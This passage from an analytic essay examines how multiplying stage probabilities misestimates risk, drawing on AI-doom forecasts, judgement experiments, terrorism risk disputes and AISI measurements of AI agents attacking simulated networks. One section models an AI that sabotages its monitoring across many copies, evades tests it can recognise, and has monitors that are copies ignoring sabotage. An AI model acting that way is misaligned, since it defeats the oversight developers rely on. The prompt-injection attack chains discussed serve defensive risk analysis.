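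Even a reliable correlation would show only that people who worry about one stage tend to worry about the others, not that the events depend on each other. Carlsmith sees little real-world connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon powerful AI arrives. He finds a link between beliefs more plausible, since evidence that Yudkowsky is right about one stage is some evidence that Yudkowsky is right about the rest.

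Links between a person's beliefs about different stages do affect the result when somebody combines several people's estimates, as with SaferAI's experts. Carlsmith's and Soares's totals average 37%, but averaging their figures for each stage and then multiplying gives only 23%.

They also affect a single forecaster who isn't sure whom to believe. The LessWrong essay compares this to a trader who has lost money betting against the market three days in a row and should hesitate to do it again on the fourth, even with a new argument about a different company. Suppose a forecaster gives Carlsmith's figures a 90% chance of being right and Soares's six figures a 10% chance. If the first three premises come true, the weight on Soares should rise to 29%, because his figures made that outcome much more likely. The chance that the last three also come true is then 44%, compared with 25% on Carlsmith's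 figures alone. The essay describes this as the main source of error in staged estimates, because people find it hard to shift towards a view whose reasoning they don't share.

### Multiplying can mislead in both directions

The habits that make a chain of stages look unlikely can also make a list of alternatives look too likely. If an analyst names six independent ways for a system to fail and gives each a cautious 50%, the probability of at least one failure is 98.4%. Each added alternative raises that probability towards 100%, just as each added stage lowers the probability of a chain towards zero. Someone who argues that "there are many ways this could go wrong" may be making this error without stating a number.

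A recent exchange contains examples of both. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. For that to happen, people must build superintelligent agents (90%), ordinary training must fail to align them (30%), better methods must also fail (30%), nobody must shut the project down after a near miss (40%), and the AI must be able to win (80%). The blogger knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because each probability was conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed.

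Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replies that saying "this is conditional" doesn't make it so, and accuses the blogger of all three habits. Harms objects, for example, that the blogger defended the figures by taking an "outside view" of each step, which means judging it from general experience instead of the details of the case. Harms applies the same approach to human survival. If humanity must survive superintelligence every year for a century, and 99% seems a reasonable guess for any one year, the chance of disaster is 63%. Here the multiplication makes disaster look likely, because survival requires getting through every stage.

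Harms also lists routes that the five steps leave out, such as people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. The blogger had separately put the chance of other AI-caused disasters at about 8%. On this point, the two disagree less about probabilities than about which disasters the 2.6% is meant to cover.

The software engineer Jeff Kaufman defends the method most directly, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that every probability was conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. For instance, he estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go bankrupt on the assumption that society hadn't collapsed. He had also considered other routes, and put the chance of physically reviving a frozen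 body, rather than simulating the brain on a computer, below 0.1%.

But Kaufman concedes that nobody can fully imagine having seen the earlier steps succeed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explains how this could affect the estimate. On Kaufman's figures, the chance that everything goes well up to and including storage is about 3%. If everything did go well that far, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later steps easier too. Checking some thirty probabilities for effects like this is daunting. Kaufman also admits that the first version of the model had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

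Kaufman's best evidence is the conversion funnel. Companies estimate how many people who see an advertisement will click on it, how many of those will open an account, and how many of those will pay. Kaufman says that multiplying these rates works much better than guessing the final figure directly. A company can calculate each conditional rate by counting how many people reach a step and how many of those continue, so nobody has to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. A security team that tests its own system can do the same. Carlsmith and Silver couldn't, because there is no large set of past AI takeover attempts or Trump candidacies to count.

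Forecasters also use the method when they have nothing to count. The discussion of Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, as saying that the best forecasters there split questions into stages "all the time". This is an anecdote, and those forecasters might have done well without the method. It is still stronger evidence than two contested examples chosen by a critic, but the right test is the larger collection of successes and failures that Kaufman requested.

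### What experiments on judgement found

Psychologists have studied the opposite mistake, judging a series of events too likely, for longer. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people choices between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. One bet required a single red draw from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Most people preferred to bet on seven red draws in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, although this had a 48% chance. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although the seven draws had a 52% chance. The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little.

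The participants overestimated the probability of the chain and underestimated that of the set of alternatives. They knew the exact probability of every draw, so both errors came from how they combined the probabilities rather than how they estimated them, and multiplication corrects both.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though added detail can't raise its probability. In the 1983 paper that states the conjunction rule, Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about social justice, and asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

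The same paper reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other half estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension that the first group probably hadn't thought of. A vivid attack scenario can raise a security team's estimates in the same way.

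The wording of the question affects how often people rate a combination as more likely than one of its parts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did.

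Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice missing branches. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start and asked what share of failures each branch would cause. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus one for "all other problems", to which they assigned 7.8%. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned a total of 39%. The second group should therefore have assigned 46.8% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Car mechanics also failed to account for the missing branches.

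This supports Yudkowsky's point about other routes, since someone who reads a list of ways an attack could happen will tend to treat it as nearly complete. It also counts against the simple remedy of adding a line for "everything else", because people give that line far too little probability.

Listing the branches separately has its own effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain it in *Support Theory*, which holds that people judge the description of an event and not the event itself. The judged probability of a description A against an alternative B is:

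P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging it. Splitting A into named parts usually raises its total support, because each part reminds people of evidence they would have overlooked. In one experiment, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. Others, who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, gave figures that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, splitting raised the total from 32% to 53%.

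About nine in ten American deaths were natural, so splitting moved one estimate towards the truth and the other away from it. The direction of the effect therefore doesn't show which figure is more accurate. The experiment also shows that splitting an event into alternatives raises its total estimated probability. Splitting it into required stages instead lowers the estimate if the estimators stay near the middle of the scale.

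### Which way each question errs

No single experiment compares all the ways of asking on the same threat. Taken together, the evidence suggests these tendencies:

| What the analyst asks for | Likely error in the total |
|---|---|
| One probability for a detailed chain | Too high, because the detail makes it vivid |
| A probability for each imagined stage, then the product | Too low, because people update too little and avoid figures near 100% |
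| One probability for "everything else" | Too low, because people don't think of what is missing |
| A probability for each alternative route, then the total | Higher than for the same routes under one heading, and often too high |
| Counts of attempts that reach and pass each step | No built-in direction, if the tests resemble real attacks |

The second row has the weakest evidence, mainly Silver's forecast, Soares's quick exercise and a plausible account of how people think. The experiments on chains and alternatives are much better established, but they used marbles, short stories and familiar causes of death rather than novel attacks.

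Splitting threats into stages distorts a ranking most when a team describes some threats in more detail than others. If the team assigns about 70% to almost any step, a threat with three steps gets an overall probability of about 34% and one with eight steps gets about 6%, regardless of how likely each threat really is. Teams can reduce this effect by describing all their scenarios at the same level of detail.

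The team can also measure the effect of splitting. In the data-leak example, reaching private data and getting it out each had a probability of 0.5, or 0.25 together. Half of the team could estimate the two steps separately while the other half estimated them as one, with both halves answering the question "Out of 100 attempts that get this far, how many succeed?" If the merged step came out at 0.4, the probability of the whole chain would rise from 2.4% to 3.8%. The team still wouldn't know which figure was right, but it would know that more than a third of the difference between the scenario and its competitors might come from how someone had divided the steps.

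## Attackers who choose, learn and try again

A chain probability, such as the 2.4% in the data-leak example, covers only one attempt along one path, even if estimated perfectly. It doesn't account for an adaptive adversary, who can choose among paths, gather information before committing to one, retry after a failure and react to the defence.

### Choice, information and retries

Suppose an outsider has ten independent paths, each with a 2.4% chance of working. Trying all ten gives a 21.6% chance of success, but an outsider who has time for only one attempt and can't tell which path would work has a 2.4% chance.

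Ten paths into one company are rarely independent. If all ten start from the same planted text and reach the private data in the same way, the first three steps succeed or fail together. Those shared steps succeed 12% of the time, and the last two then succeed 20% of the time on each path, independently of the other paths. The chance that at least one path works is therefore 0.12 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 10.7%, and adding more paths could not raise it above 12%.

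Information lets an attacker find an open path without attacking the closed ones. If the 2.4% reflects uncertainty about whether a path is open, rather than luck in each attempt, an outsider who could test all ten paths in private would have a 21.6% chance of success with only one real attempt.

Testing part of a chain is often easier than attempting all of it. If the company's agent is a commercial product, the outsider can buy the same product and try different wordings on it without the company seeing the failures. Suppose each wording has an independent 40% chance of being one that the product follows. After ten wordings, the outsider has a 99.4% chance of having found one that works, which raises the probability that the whole chain succeeds from 2.4% to 6.0%. This calculation assumes that the company's agent behaves like the outsider's copy, which may be wrong if the company has added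 its own filters.

Retrying helps an attacker much more when a failure doesn't send them back to the first step. An outsider who runs the whole chain three times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.976³, or 7.0%, and needs 29 attempts before success is more likely than not. If the outsider can instead keep their progress and try each of the first four steps up to three times, the chances of passing those steps rise to 93.6%, 78.4%, 87.5% and 87.5%. The fifth step, in which the leak must go unnoticed, stays at 40% because the attacker can't retry it once someone notices. The overall chance of success is then 22.5%, more than nine times the 2.4% for a single run. This takes at most 13 tries at individual steps, compared with up to 15 for three runs of the whole chain.

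These figures depend on every try having a fresh chance of success, but some failures are permanent. If the 50% chance of reaching private data reflects doubt about whether the agent has access to it at all, retrying that step won't help, and the 22.5% falls to 12.8%. If every step were like that, the chance would stay at 2.4% however often the outsider tried.

### When failed tries alert the defender

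The figures also assume that the outsider can fail without consequences. Some of the adaptive attack-tree models drop that assumption, and so does the table below, where the outsider has to stop as soon as the company learns of the attack. The company always learns of it if someone notices the leak at the fifth step, so even the first row is lower than 21.6% and 7.0%.

| Failed tries at the first four steps that alert the company | Ten paths, one attempt each | Whole chain, three attempts | First four steps, three tries each |
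|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 6.8% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 6.1% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| All | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

If a company catches half of the outsider's failed attempts, the outsider loses most of the benefit of persistence. Having ten paths to try then helps the outsider only slightly more than having three attempts at one path.

Attackers can avoid this defence by rehearsing on their own machines, where failures don't raise alerts. At a 50% alert rate, an outsider who rehearses the wording and attacks once has a 6.0% chance of success, which is better than the chance from three unrehearsed attempts. Because attackers can rehearse, a defence's record against a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to its strength. Tests published in 2025 showed that defences for AI systems do far worse against attackers who adapt to them than against attacks chosen in advance.

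### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts were arguing about adaptive adversaries well before anyone attacked an AI agent. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. It applied probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method nuclear engineers use for reactor accidents. Its event tree had at least 16 stages, from the terrorists' first decision to the consequences of the attack. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for events such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and acquiring it.

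DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, and questioned how the assessment modelled terrorists. According to its chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the event tree treated deliberate decisions as random events, with probabilities that didn't depend on how much harm each choice would do. The committee recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

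Five committee members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), summarised the case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They argue that giving every event a small probability and multiplying these together produces a small number that understates each threat. If DHS had assessed the attacks of 11 September 2001 this way, they say, experts would have given low probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to planes as the weapon, and the risk would have looked insignificant.

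A small probability for one combination of target and weapon can be correct. If terrorists were certain to attack and equally likely to pick any of 100 combinations, each would have a probability of 1%, and together they would add up to 100%. The error is to treat the choice as random when the attacker knows which options are better. Suppose nine of the outsider's ten paths work 1% of the time and the tenth works 15% of the time. An analyst who considers all ten equally likely to be chosen expects 2.4% of attacks to succeed, but an outsider who knows the best path will succeed 15% of the time.

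The committee wanted the terrorists' choices to be an output of the analysis instead of an input, and proposed three kinds of model. The first was a decision tree in which the terrorist always takes the branch with the highest expected damage. The second was a three-step optimisation in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The third used game theory. The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the attackers, as an inexpensive way to learn what the analysts have overlooked.

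DHS (2008) answered a draft of the report with a detailed rebuttal. It argued that the proposed models assume the attacker always knows which early choices will eventually do the most damage, when even the US government, after a decade of modelling, couldn't always predict the consequences of a biological attack. DHS said the models would need data on the consequences terrorists expect, which may differ from the real ones, and that nobody had this data. It also denied that its assessment had ignored the terrorists' intelligence, saying that the experts had considered the terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. After the final report came out, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions.

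The argument then moved to the journal *Risk Analysis*. Steven Bennett, who had managed the DHS assessment, co-wrote a defence of PRA, and Gerald Brown, who had sat on the review committee, co-wrote a paper criticising PRA.

In the defence, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, start from a common formula:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

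They accept that the probability of an attack is the hardest of the three to estimate, but think that numbers are still clearer than words. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Its lead author meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but State Department readers assumed something much lower. The other authors had meant odds ranging from 20–80 to 80–20. Numbers would have exposed the disagreement, though they might not have been accurate.

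Ezell and colleagues respond to the objection that terrorists adapt by saying that analysts can estimate the probabilities for today's defences and estimate them again when the defences change. All probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and they see "no fundamental difference" here between terrorism and natural hazards or engineered systems. They add that a defender often can't tell whether the adversary has noticed a new defence, so they would show decision-makers both the old and the revised estimates. They recommend using several methods together and don't claim that probabilistic risk analysis is sufficient on its own.

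### Rankings that change what they rank

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorism risks differ fundamentally from natural hazards, because an attack, unlike an earthquake, may depend on someone's risk analysis.

In their first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them. The attacker also avoids the bottom two, which look too hard, and carries out the third. Because the attacker used the ranking, the two attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

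In the second example, the attacker has no idea which attack would work and uses whichever one the defender's experts rate most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking self-fulfilling. A list in random order would be just as accurate, because the attacker would follow that too.

Both examples require the attacker to know the ranking or infer it from the defences. Where that is possible, nobody can judge a ranking's accuracy without knowing how the attacker will use it, because the same list, if both attackers saw it, would be wrong about one and right about the other.

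Brown and Cox then show that PRA can mislead even if the ranking stays secret, because the formula doesn't specify when an attacker decides to attack. Suppose the data-leak chain has a 15% chance of working on the one day in ten when the security team is short of staff, and a 1% chance on other days. The average is again 2.4%, but an outsider who waits for the right day succeeds in 15% of attempts. A less patient outsider attacks more often but succeeds in a smaller share of attempts.

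### Two attack plans

In the main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

An analyst who knows only the two percentages predicts the attacker will choose B and puts the whole budget there. This saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the budget would save 480,000.

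But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which works 30% of the time. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget now saves 576,000 (480,000 from attacks with B and 96,000 from attacks with A). Splitting the budget is now the better defence, although the success rates of the two plans have not changed.

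The last column of the table covers an attacker who can test both plans and prefers A if both would work.

| | No research | Tests B only | Tests A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker uses A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the attacker uses B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Chance of any attack | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Chance of a successful attack | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Lives saved by defending against B | 540,000 | 540,000 | 378,000 |
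| Lives saved by splitting the budget | 480,000 | 576,000 | 576,000 |

By Brown and Cox's own figures, better information for the attacker raises the risk in the last case, although they conclude that it may reduce the threat and call this the case with the lowest risk to the defender. An attacker who learns that neither plan would work doesn't attack, so the chance of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72. But every attack this attacker launches succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 0.72, compared with 0.6 for an attacker who does no research. Without any defence, the expected number of deaths rises from 600,000 to 720,000. Their conclusion would hold only if failed attacks also did a great deal of harm. Their related suggestion, that a defender can deter attackers by revealing how good the defences are, doesn't depend on this conclusion.

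In the same example, suppose an analyst correctly predicts that an attacker who tests B will use it 60% of the time and A 40% of the time, but keeps the original success rates. The formula then gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.48. The attacker uses B only when the test shows it will work, so B's success rate when used should be 1, which gives the right answer of 0.72. The formula works with the right conditional probabilities. Ezell and colleagues are therefore correct that probability theory can handle an informed attacker, and Brown and Cox are also correct that an analyst who asks experts how often B works will get the wrong number.

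Past data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox imagine a case in which elite attackers mostly used type A attacks and ordinary attackers mostly used type B. The records omit this and show that A succeeded 46% of the time and B 11%, so A looks like the weak point.

| Success rate | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary attackers | 5% | 10% |
| All attackers | 46% | 11% |

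Both groups in fact do better with B. If the defender strengthened defences against A and everyone switched to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%, assuming each group's success rates stayed the same. As in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, skill is a common cause, but here it affects which attack people choose as well as how often they succeed. The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, so a real analyst would have reason to doubt it.

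### The exchange that followed

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox quote both objections in their reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). They answer that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample, however small, is enough to disprove a general claim.

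The argument from counterexamples is logically sound, but it shows only that PRA can recommend the wrong defence, not how often it does so in practice. The paper also cites research in which expert forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. That finding would also count against the paper's own preferred methods, to the extent that they rely on experts to judge what attackers could find out.

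Brown and Cox advise choosing a defence that does acceptably well under every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, rather than guessing which attack is most likely. In the table above, that defence is splitting the budget, which never leaves more than 144,000 expected deaths, while defending only against B can leave 342,000. Such robust rules perform somewhat worse in the expected case. Here, the loss is 60,000 lives if the attacker does no research.

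### Adversarial risk analysis

A third approach keeps the probabilities but derives them from a model of the attacker. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines statistical risk analysis with game theory.

Game theory usually assumes that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, and know that the other side knows them, but attackers hide theirs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) adds that game theory tends to recommend expensive defences because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. Ordinary risk analysis doesn't assume this, but according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019) it can't represent an opponent's strategic thinking.

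Adversarial risk analysis takes the defender's side and treats the attacker's choice as uncertain. When the attacker can see the defence before acting, the defender compares defences by their expected harm:

Expected harm of defence d = sum over attacks a of P(a given d) × harm(d, a)

The new part is how the analyst estimates P(a given d). The analyst models the decision from the attacker's point of view, including what the attacker wants and how likely they think each attack is to work. Since the analyst is unsure of these inputs, each gets a probability distribution. A computer then draws many simulated attackers from the distributions and works out which attack each would choose against defence d. The share that choose attack a is the estimate of P(a given d). The analyst repeats this for every defence and picks the one with the lowest expected harm.

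In the data-leak example, the outsider can get the data out by email, which gives the whole chain a 2.4% chance of success, or through an image address, which gives it a 1.44% chance. Suppose the company simulates 1,000 outsiders, of whom 800 choose email and 200 choose the image address. On average, 22.1 of them succeed. If the company blocks email and assumes that nobody changes plans, it expects to stop 19.2 leaks. But suppose a second simulation, with email blocked, shows 500 of the 800 switching to the image address and 300 giving up. The image address then accounts for 700 attempts and an average of 10.1 leaks, so the block stops only 12. The company can compare that figure with the number of leaks it would stop by spending the same money on a step that both routes share.

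The approach answers objections from both sides of the bioterrorism dispute. The analysis produces the attack probabilities, as the committee wanted. The imaginary attackers act on their own beliefs, which can be wrong, so they don't need to know which attack would do the most damage. The analyst doesn't have to assume that they are rational either. Banks and colleagues describe a mixture in which the opponent has a one-third chance each of following game theory, not thinking strategically, and planning against a defender who doesn't think strategically.

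For Brown and Cox's two plans, the choice depends on the probability r that the attacker can test plan B. Splitting the budget saves 480,000 + 96,000 × r lives and defending against B saves 540,000, so splitting is better if r is above 62.5%. A defender who can't say whether r is 30% or 90% can't choose yet, but knows what to find out about the attacker.

The main drawback is the effort required. Banks and colleagues identify the attacker's action as the hardest quantity to estimate, and estimating it may require further models. If the attacker can't see the defence, the defender has to estimate what the attacker expects, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. In practice, the analyst stops when they have no more information to use and enters a distribution that assumes very little. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason more than two levels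 deep except in highly structured games such as chess.

Computer security often avoids the regress because attackers can probe a system before they attack it. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) therefore models the defender as moving first and the attacker as responding. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues recommend the method for questioning experts. The analyst asks them what the attacker wants and believes, instead of how likely an attack is. Their answers are still guesses, and the simulation will turn them into precise-looking attack probabilities even if the guesses are badly wrong.

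### When the AI system is the adversary

In some scenarios that worry alignment researchers, the attacker is the AI system itself. Training might leave a model disposed to act against its developers in certain situations, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. This changes the calculation because a developer may run thousands of copies of the model, which share the same dispositions and together encounter a very large number of opportunities to act on them.

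Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance a model has such a disposition. If it does, each opportunity has a 0.1% chance of ending in successful sabotage. The copies meet 10,000 opportunities in total.

| What the analyst assumes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One opportunity | 0.005% |
| 10,000 opportunities, with a new 5% chance of the disposition each time | 39.3% |
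| 10,000 opportunities and one shared disposition | 5.0% |
| The same, but sabotage gets caught at 1% of opportunities and the developer then withdraws every copy | 0.45% |

With 10,000 opportunities, a model that has the disposition is almost certain to succeed eventually if nothing stops it, so the probability for the whole deployment is close to the original 5%. The plain product for one opportunity is a thousand times too low. Treating the copies as independent gives a figure about eight times too high, because the disposition is a common cause that either all the copies share or none do.

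The last row shows how a shared disposition can also help the defender. The company learns little about the next outsider from catching one, but one clear case of sabotage by a copy is evidence about every other copy, and the developer can withdraw them all. The outcome then depends on whether a success or a detection comes first. At each opportunity, detection is ten times as likely as success, so sabotage succeeds first in one case out of eleven. More opportunities hardly change that fraction.

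The protection depends on what developers do with the evidence. If they dismiss half of the detected cases as harmless glitches and carry on, the 0.45% rises to 0.83%. A patient model that acted only when the chance of getting caught was no higher than the chance of success would raise it to 2.5%, given enough such opportunities. If the monitor is another copy of the same model, the disposition that leads to the sabotage may also lead the monitor to ignore it.

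Developers can run many copies too, before any of them does real work. If a model with the disposition would reveal it in 1% of test situations, 500 independent tests would have a 99.3% chance of exposing it. That figure is reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble the situations in which the model would act. A model that can tell tests from real use may never fail a test, however many the developer runs. When researchers publish their threat rankings and descriptions of their tests and monitoring, that text can also enter the training data of later models, which recreates the conditions for Brown and Cox's self-defeating ranking.

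### When the plain product is too low or too high

Multiplying the step estimates for one attempt is likely to give too low a figure for the risk when:

- the attacker has other paths to the same harm, and the figure covers only one
- the attacker can rehearse in private, or wait until conditions are good
- failed steps can be tried again without losing the progress already made
- many attackers, or many copies of one AI system, each get a chance and one success is enough
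- a common cause, such as skill or weak monitoring, makes several steps easier together
- the estimates for later steps describe an average attacker instead of one who has passed the earlier steps.

It is likely to give too high a figure when:

- success at one step makes another harder, as when a blunt command works on the agent but attracts attention
- the estimates for different steps come from different methods that no single attacker could combine
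- the defender can react partway through, but the step estimates assume a defender who does nothing
- the list leaves out a step that the attacker has to complete
- the analyst reads it as the chance that the harm will happen, although few people who could attempt the chain would want to.

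## What measured AI attack chains show

Most of the step probabilities so far were invented or came from expert judgement. Kaufman's conversion funnel suggests a better way to estimate them, which is to run the chain many times and count how many attempts get past each step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes close to this with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into.

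### A 32-step attack

One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

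AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first to finish "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computer network, before reaching the industrial equipment.

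Both ranges were easier than a real attack. AISI gave the agents network access at the start, included no active defenders, and did not penalize setting off alerts. The 30% for Mythos Preview therefore applies only to an attacker already inside an undefended network. If an outsider had a 10% chance of getting inside, the whole attack would succeed 3% of the time, and an active defender would lower that further.

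The agent can also keep working on a step after a mistake, until it has used 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The measured step probability is therefore the chance of passing the step within that budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit, and AISI expects it would get further with more tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. At those prices, many attackers could afford the repeated attempts described in the previous section.

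### Are the steps equally hard?

The simplest model of such a chain gives every step the same probability p, independent of the others. The agent takes the steps in order and stops at the first one it can't pass. The chance of completing at least k steps is then pᵏ, and adding these chances together gives the average:

Average number of steps completed = p + p² + … + p³²

If each of the 32 steps had the same probability p of success, Mythos Preview's average of 22 completed steps would require a p of about 0.976. It would then finish 0.976³², or 46%, of its attempts, but it finished only 30%. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would require a p of about 0.953, which implies that about 22% of its attempts should finish, but none did.

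A bottleneck, a step at which most attempts fail, would explain why both models finished less often than their averages imply. Suppose Mythos Preview always passed the first 18 steps, passed the nineteenth 30% of the time, and then always finished. It would complete 22.2 steps on average and finish 30% of its attempts, which matches both results. Many other patterns would also match, so the example doesn't show which step is hard. By contrast, if some attempts went well throughout and others went badly from the start, more of them would finish than the average suggests.

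Some more direct evidence of a bottleneck comes from GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. But AISI warns that such a stall may occur either because the model lacks the skill for one particular step or because it can't keep planning and working over a long task. In the second case, a defender who made step 12 harder would gain little, because the model would have stalled at some point anyway.

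Ten attempts are also too few to rule out the possibility that the steps are equally hard. A model with a true completion rate of 46% would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and one with a rate of 22% would finish none about 9% of the time. Even if the steps were equally hard, the average number of steps completed over ten attempts would typically be off by three or four. Neither shortfall is convincing on its own, though both are in the direction we would expect from a bottleneck.

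The improvement from 3 finishes to 6 may be due to chance, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. If the improvement was real and all steps are equally hard, the model's chance of passing each step rose slightly, from 0.963 to 0.984. If a single step was the bottleneck instead, the model became twice as likely to pass that step and needn't have improved at any other.

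"Cooling Tower" shows that a step probability from one chain may not apply to another. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At 0.984 per step, the later Mythos Preview should have finished it 89% of the time. It finished 30% of the time, which implies about 0.84 per step. The designers of a range decide what counts as one step, so an attack with few steps can still be hard.

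### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

A version of the equal-steps model, with minutes in place of steps, already existed for AI agents in general. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a single number per agent explained METR's results on research and engineering tasks well. The agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, so its success rate halves with each additional fixed length of task, which Ord calls its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. One reason to expect this, given in Forethought's edition of the essay, is that a task is a series of steps, and failing at any of them could end the attempt.

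Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a model in which the failure rate can change during the task:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

Here t is the time a human would need, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and κ controls how the failure rate changes during a task. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, as Ord assumed. If κ is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute as it gets further into the task without failing. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans.

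The table shows what this means for an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 20 hours | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 12% |

Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because κ was clearly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since adding a parameter never worsens the fit.

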